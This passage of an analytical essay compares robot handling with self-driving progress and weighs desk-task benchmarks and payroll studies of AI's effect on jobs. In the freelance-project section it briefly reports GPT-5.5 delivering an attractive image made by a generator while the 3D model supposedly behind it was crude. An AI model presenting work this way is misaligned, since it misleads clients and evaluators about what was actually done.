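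| Success rate per item | Failures per shift | Minutes of help | Robots one worker could look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 144 | 288 | about 2 |
| 99% | 14 | 29 | about 17 |
| 99.9% | 1.4 | 3 | about 167 |

The robots in the first and last rows look nearly the same on video. A one-minute video shows three items, and a robot with a 90% success rate gets all three right 73% of the time. In the warehouse, one robot does about half of a worker's job at best, while the other almost eliminates the need for a worker.

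The table also suggests that handling robots could replace many workers long before they work entirely alone. At 99%, one person looking after robots could do the work of 17, if people also took 20 seconds per item and the robots didn't all fail at once. Robots that worked at half the speed would fail half as often per shift, so one person could look after twice as many and get the same output. However, the warehouse would have to buy twice as many robots.

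### Reasons to expect handling to catch up faster than driving did

Robot developers start with much better tools than the teams in the desert had. A general vision model can already recognise most household objects, and visual perception was improving quickly in late 2026. A language model can break "clear the table" into steps. If most of the knowledge a robot needs about the world transfers from these models, the robot only has to learn the movements.

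Handling errors also tend to do less harm than driving errors, since a robot can pick up a shirt it drops, but a car's mistake at a junction may kill someone. A warehouse can therefore put a mediocre robot to work, collect data from its failures and improve it, much as people began using chatbots that often made mistakes.

Falling AI prices may lower the cost of using robots more than the price of motors and batteries suggests. Sartor and colleagues point out that installing a robot, fitting it into a firm's work, and finding people who can program and maintain it are major barriers compared with the cost of the hardware. A robot that could follow spoken instructions would need much less of this work. If it makes up most of the total cost, robots could quickly become cheaper to use even without cheaper hardware.

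### Reasons to expect it to take longer

A car has only a few controls, and driving well is mostly a matter of avoiding contact with other objects. A robot that handles objects has to touch them, often while moving many joints at once, and a soft object such as a shirt changes shape when gripped. If dexterity is hard because evolution refined it for so long, as Erdil argues, better language models may not help robots much with handling.

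Data are also harder to get for robots than for cars. Every car has roughly the same controls, and a test car with a person at the wheel gathers useful data from its first day on the road. Robots have different arms and hands, and no large fleet of them does ordinary housework. Skild AI uses simulated bodies to try to get around this, but Urwin notes that models are still prone to errors in their data and to hallucination, and that synthetic data doesn't remove the problem.

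Handling also covers far more kinds of work than driving. Training a model to pack boxes may do very little to help it wire a house. Robots will most likely start where conditions are easiest, as Waymo did. Boris Yangel, Humanoid's head of AI, expects them to take over simple jobs first, such as moving parts along an assembly line, packing items and sorting stock. A factory can keep the lighting and the position of every part constant, but a plumber has to work with whatever is behind a customer's wall. Two jobs that need the same dexterity could therefore be automated many years apart.

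### Compared with language

Language models went from competence to wide use much faster than self-driving cars did. GPT-3, which could write passable paragraphs on most subjects, came out in 2020, and ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. Self-driving cars took 13 years to get from the mock city to a public service, and 19 to reach half a million rides a week.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because ChatGPT's users can read its answers and ignore the bad ones, while a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel. A chatbot is more like a car that steers and brakes while the driver watches, and IIHS notes that such systems are widely available. Models have also been slow to become reliable enough for language work that nobody checks. Part of the gap between driving and language therefore comes from comparing full automation of driving with language tools that help a worker.

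Hardware explains much of the rest. A chatbot can reach new users through phones they already own, but Waymo needs more cars to provide more rides. Its fleet provides about 110 rides per car each week, so a million weekly rides would take about 9,000 cars at that rate, twice as many as it has. Robots will face the same limit after they have learned to handle objects.

The timeline for self-driving cars doesn't directly predict the one for robot handling, because nobody knows which point on it robots have reached. If the best handling robots of 2026 are where cars were in 2007, 13 years before a public service, the same pace would bring a public service in 2039. If they are where cars were in 2015, when one passenger rode alone, it would come in 2031.

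### What to measure

The most useful figure would be how long a robot works between human interventions, at a stated speed and in places its developer has never seen. The number of hours worked should be reported with it. Federal rules require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars but not the miles driven, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage. Remote help should count as an intervention too. In February 2026 Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their remote staff step in.

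Short demonstrations can't show how often a robot fails. If a robot succeeds $n$ times in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After twenty perfect attempts, the rate could still be about 14% (the $3/n$ approximation is slightly off for so few attempts). Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

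A packing robot could make those 3,000 attempts in only 17 hours. The same kind of test takes much longer for driving. People have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, so a new driverless car would need to go about 14 million miles without one to show that it was safer. Developers of handling robots could therefore find out within days whether a change has helped, which is another reason they might progress faster than carmakers did. However, they would have to spread the attempts over many sites, because a robot that never fails in one warehouse may fail often in the next.

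Repeating the test every few months would show how quickly performance is improving. If the time between interventions doubles at a steady rate, forecasters can estimate the wait from the number of doublings still needed, as with METR's time horizons. Going from ten minutes to a full eight-hour shift takes 5.6 doublings, which would take less than three years with a doubling time of six months and more than eleven with a doubling time of two years. Under the square-root model of rare situations, doublings could also get slower as the easy failures run out, so the last few tests would be more useful for forecasting than the first.

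A building inspector's site visit involves more walking and looking than handling, so it could be automated before a mason's work. But it needs a different test, because a robot could go through many houses without asking for help and still miss cracked joists, and nobody might find out for years. A better test would be to send robots and inspectors separately through the same houses, including some with known defects, and compare what they find.

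## Whether whole jobs follow the scores of their tasks

Desk jobs provide better evidence than house inspection of what happens to a job once AI can do most of its tasks. AI already does many desk tasks well, while robots that inspect houses are still rare. If task scores predicted the automation of whole jobs, AI that wrote good reports and spreadsheets could also complete the projects they belong to, and firms would soon need fewer people in the jobs most exposed to AI. Researchers have looked for both effects.

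### Well-specified tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, OpenAI, which built the test, was reporting 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

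Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rates newer models on the same tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead, but it compares them only with each other, not with people. Still, AI now usually matches or beats experienced professionals at well-specified desk tasks.

Specifying the tasks can be much of the difficulty of a job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. They also left out tasks that depend on talking to people, on a firm's own software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. Their 220 test tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 tasks they counted in O\*NET for these occupations, so even a perfect score would leave most of the work untested.

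Checking the AI's work also takes time. Suppose an expert reviews each result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$E[T] = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the time for the review, $w$ the share of results that are good enough and $H$ the time the expert needs to do the task alone. Patwardhan and colleagues measured averages of 404 minutes for $H$ and 109 for $R$. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the experts, so $M$ was under five minutes. With its success rate of 39%, the expected time is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

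If $w$ rose to GPT-5.5's 84.9% and nothing else changed, the work would go 2.3 times as fast. Even with a success rate of 100%, it would go only 3.6 times as fast if somebody still spent 109 minutes checking each result. Firms could save that time by skipping the review, but experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing results, or nearly 2% of everything it produced, to be catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis.

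### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 complete projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done them. One is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another is a browser game in which players merge falling objects. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

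AI did far worse on these projects than on single tasks. GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on 39% of the GDPval tasks but on only 1.7% of the freelance projects. Scores then rose quickly:

| AI system | Score published | Projects completed | Number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
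| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though Clark (2026) reports the highest as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Part of the rise came from giving the agents more resources. In 2025 the agents that used a desktop had an hour by default, and the average attempt cost $2.34. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its work. It also raised the spending limit to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which isn't far below the median freelancer's fee.

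The gap between tasks and projects could simply come from many small chances to fail, as with the runs of correct answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. If a project had ten parts and a client would reject it for one bad part, a success rate of 69% on each part would produce the 2.5% in the table, and a rate of 92% would produce the 41.3%.

But if that were the main reason, longer projects should fail more often, since they presumably have more parts. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or slightly higher for projects that had taken freelancers longer. AI took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours, yet it couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. This fits the bottleneck view better, because success seems to depend on whether the project needs a skill that AI lacks.

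Scores on tasks and projects can also move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra gained about 90 points over its predecessor on a test of multi-week office projects but lost about 45 on the GDPval tasks. Astra took about half as many steps on those tasks, so its lower score may reflect less work on each task rather than less ability.

### How much sight and sound explain

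Most of the freelance projects involve pictures or sound. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, a summary of the paper, lists 69% as video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, audio, architecture or product design. That leaves about 74 projects. Even if all six of Manus's successes had been among these, it would have completed only 8% of them, so the early gap wasn't confined to the seven main audiovisual fields. But these 74 also include illustration, interior design and logos, so the breakdown can't show how well AI did on projects with no visual element.

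The successes complicate the picture because many were visual or audio work. In 2025, agents produced acceptable logos, advertisements and sound effects. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that couldn't check their work and fix the mistakes, especially in architecture, games and web development. About 46% of results were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% included corrupted files and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from each angle. Some results had more than one problem. Better vision would help agents catch the inconsistent house, but they don't need it to detect a corrupted file.

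One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model supposedly behind the picture was crude and misshapen. A client would notice this only by opening the model. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace human evaluators, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. The Center thinks the judge failed because it was bad at operating the same software that the agents struggled with.

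GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 39% on GDPval, and Fable 5.2 reached a similar 41.3% on the freelance projects 15 months later. The freelance projects have greater visual and audio demands, but they are also longer and need a wider range of software, so the visual and audio demands alone probably account for less than the full 15-month delay. Nobody yet knows how long AI will take to get from 41.3% on the freelance projects to the 84.9% that GPT-5.5 reached on GDPval.

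Results from newer models suggest that better vision helps AI complete freelance projects but isn't enough on its own. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's score for reading charts rose from 44.8% to 73.4%, and the share of freelance projects completed rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. GPT-6 Astra reads charts almost as well as Fable 5.2, at 71.0%, and scored 95.9% on a test of computer-aided design, according to OpenAI, but it completes only half as many projects. Fable 5.2 also improved at automating business workflows, so some of its progress on the projects may have come from handling long tasks better.

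Mazeika and colleagues left client meetings, teamwork and physical work out of all these scores. They also left out most writing, which AI could often do already. The 41.3% is therefore not an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do, let alone how many freelancers it will replace.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) follows millions of workers until September 2025, using records from ADP, which runs the payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew.

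The 16% comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison of more and less exposed workers at the same firm in the same month. This removes effects that hit the whole firm. For example, rising interest rates may make a software company hire less in every department, whether or not AI can do the work. The comparison doesn't remove differences within a firm that have nothing to do with AI, since a firm may have other reasons to cut its junior programmers and keep its junior salespeople.

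In an August 2026 update with data to June, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) switched to a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed occupations was lower by

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} = 19\%.$$

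The same measure gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened by more than the difference between the two headline figures (16% and 19%).

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and pay has hardly changed. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace human work, while employment is flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to support workers. There is no sign of widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with about 6% overall.

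Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves point out three problems with blaming AI for the gap:

- It shrinks once they account for the education that occupations require. Exposed jobs tend to need more education, so something else may have hurt the market for graduates. But AI may be good at exactly what people learn from books, in which case education is part of how AI has its effect.
- More and less exposed occupations had already drifted apart at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.
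- The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms that opened after it began.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. Interest rates also don't explain why the gap depends on both workers' age and how people use AI. I find these replies fairly convincing evidence that interest rates didn't cause the whole gap. The replies don't show how much of the 19% is due to AI, and the researchers don't claim to know.

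### Studies that find less

Unemployment figures show little effect from AI. EIG (2025), a US think tank, found that unemployment had risen by 0.94 percentage points even among the least exposed fifth of workers, and called AI's effect on jobs "invisible" by this measure. Massenkoff and McCrory, using their measure of observed exposure, also found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations. They did find a barely statistically significant 14% relative fall in the hiring of young workers. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or chosen other careers, and surveys record job changes imperfectly.

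These results don't necessarily conflict with the payroll data. A graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a shop assistant isn't unemployed, but there is still one fewer young programmer. Massenkoff and McCrory are cautious about exposure measures in general. In their report for Anthropic, they cite an earlier study that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

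The effects of earlier forms of AI were also easier to see inside firms than across the economy. Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) studied US online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. Workplaces whose tasks suited the AI of the time advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs, but they couldn't detect an effect on total employment in occupations exposed to AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* gives a reason why a job's average score may be a poor guide to employment. Using data from 2010 to 2023, it found that demand for labour fell more where average AI exposure was higher, but that the loss was smaller where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. For example, two jobs could each have ten equal tasks and an average exposure of 0.4. In one, AI can do four tasks completely and can't help with the other six, so the worker can spend the freed time on those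 six. In the other, AI does 40% of every task, so the worker has no untouched task to move to. On this evidence, the first job is safer even though the averages are the same.

This supports Gans and Goldfarb's idea that workers can concentrate on the tasks AI leaves them. But the evidence is about how much labour firms want, and it doesn't show when AI will be able to do the remaining six tasks. Most of the period was before chatbots.

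### Levanon's case against the rankings

The economist Gad Levanon goes further and argues that the rankings are wrong in both directions. In his view, they overstate the near-term risk to managers, engineers and lawyers, and understate what is already happening to clerks and sales staff. He uses a federal survey of about 1.1 million workplaces and compares each occupation's growth with that of the industries it belongs to, so a job doesn't look threatened just because its industry is shrinking. The figures are percentages per year:

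| Occupation | 2015–19 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and record clerks | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Customer service representatives | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| Art and design workers | +2.8 | −2.7 |
| Secretaries | −2.5 | +0.9 |
| Human resources specialists | +6.6 | +1.6 |
| Lawyers | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Engineers | +1.6 | +2.9 |

Across 29 groups of white-collar occupations, growth had a correlation of +0.28 with Felten and colleagues' score and +0.05 with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Levanon says both correlations should be clearly negative if the scores measured the risk of losing jobs.

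With only 29 groups, these correlations are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.59 for the first and from −0.32 to +0.41 for the second. The data rule out a strong negative relation but not a weak one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the 2023 ratings for their main comparison and found a widening gap among young workers. The two results are compatible, because Levanon counts workers of all ages, and the ratings may predict who gets hired better than they predict how many people an occupation employs.

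Levanon thinks the important difference between jobs is how codifiable they are, meaning how far a firm can reduce them to a process it can specify and check. Little remains of a records clerk's job if AI takes over the codifiable tasks, while a manager still has to persuade people and answer for decisions. Similar jobs can therefore go in different directions. Employment of computer programmers, who write code to someone else's design, is shrinking. Employment of software developers, who also decide what to build, grew by about 2% a year, and employment of data scientists grew by about 17%.

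The main weakness of this argument is that Levanon judged which jobs were codifiable after seeing which had shrunk. Secretaries fit the argument poorly, since their work sounds codifiable but their numbers have started to grow. Levanon suggests that earlier software had already automated the codifiable part of their work, and concedes that this explanation came after the fact. Part of the fall in the number of programmers also came from employers renaming them developers.

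A different objection, from a reader, is that companies had hired too many office staff between 2020 and 2022 and would have cut back anyway. Adjusting for industry can't separate this from the effect of AI. Levanon replies to similar doubts that there is no reason for a general slowdown to hit the more codifiable of two neighbouring jobs harder. That is a fair point, but a company that has hired too many people may well start by cutting those whose work is easiest to hand to someone else.

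Levanon has at least made testable predictions. He expects employment of claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists to start falling within two or three years. All three occupations were still growing or roughly flat in his data. If they shrink while neighbouring jobs with similar exposure scores grow, codifiability will look like a useful addition to the scores.

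### Bottlenecks in offices and on building sites

The employment evidence partly fits the bottleneck view. Jobs don't disappear in proportion to their exposure scores, and those that keep growing often include work that is hard to specify or check. The fall in hiring of beginners also fits Gans's argument that the most expert job can survive while the junior job below it disappears. A senior programmer who can judge AI's code may need fewer juniors to write it.

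But the same facts have other explanations. Levanon notes that the spread of AI creates work for developers, so their numbers could grow even if AI could do most of what they do. Slow adoption would also keep experienced workers in their jobs for a while. To show that AI's lack of a skill protects a job, researchers would need to see employment in that job change when AI gains the skill. AI's score on whole freelance projects more than doubled in late 2026, but the latest payroll data in these studies end in June.

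We can learn almost nothing about grounded perception from this evidence. The most exposed occupations are desk jobs, in which people rarely have to make sense of a physical scene. GDPval leaves out physical tasks, and the freelance projects exclude even local photography. An AI that misses a mistake in a 3D model of a bathroom has failed at visual work on a screen, which is quite different from finding a leak behind a real bath.

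Physical jobs with low exposure scores don't help much to show whether jobs follow their task scores either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young nursing aides remained stable or grew, but it might have done so even if AI could see perfectly, because nobody was selling a robot that could do the work. Levanon found a clear decline linked to technology in one physical job, hand packaging, where workers lost work to automated packaging lines. Firms had changed the packing process to suit the machines, so the decline isn't evidence that robots could pack the way people do.

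These studies include few jobs that mix desk work with work on site, though such jobs would reveal the most. Levanon's method works only for occupations spread over several industries, so it leaves out most of healthcare, including many jobs that mix paperwork with hands-on care. The number of training places for radiologists kept rising after AI became able to read some scans. Radiologists come closer to this mix, but they look at images that a machine has already made.

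A better comparison could use payroll records to track young building inspectors and young office workers whose jobs have similar exposure scores. If firms and cities kept hiring inspectors while they cut back on the office workers, the need to visit sites would be a likely reason. Researchers would still have to account for the law, because many places require a human inspector whether or not a machine can detect cracks.
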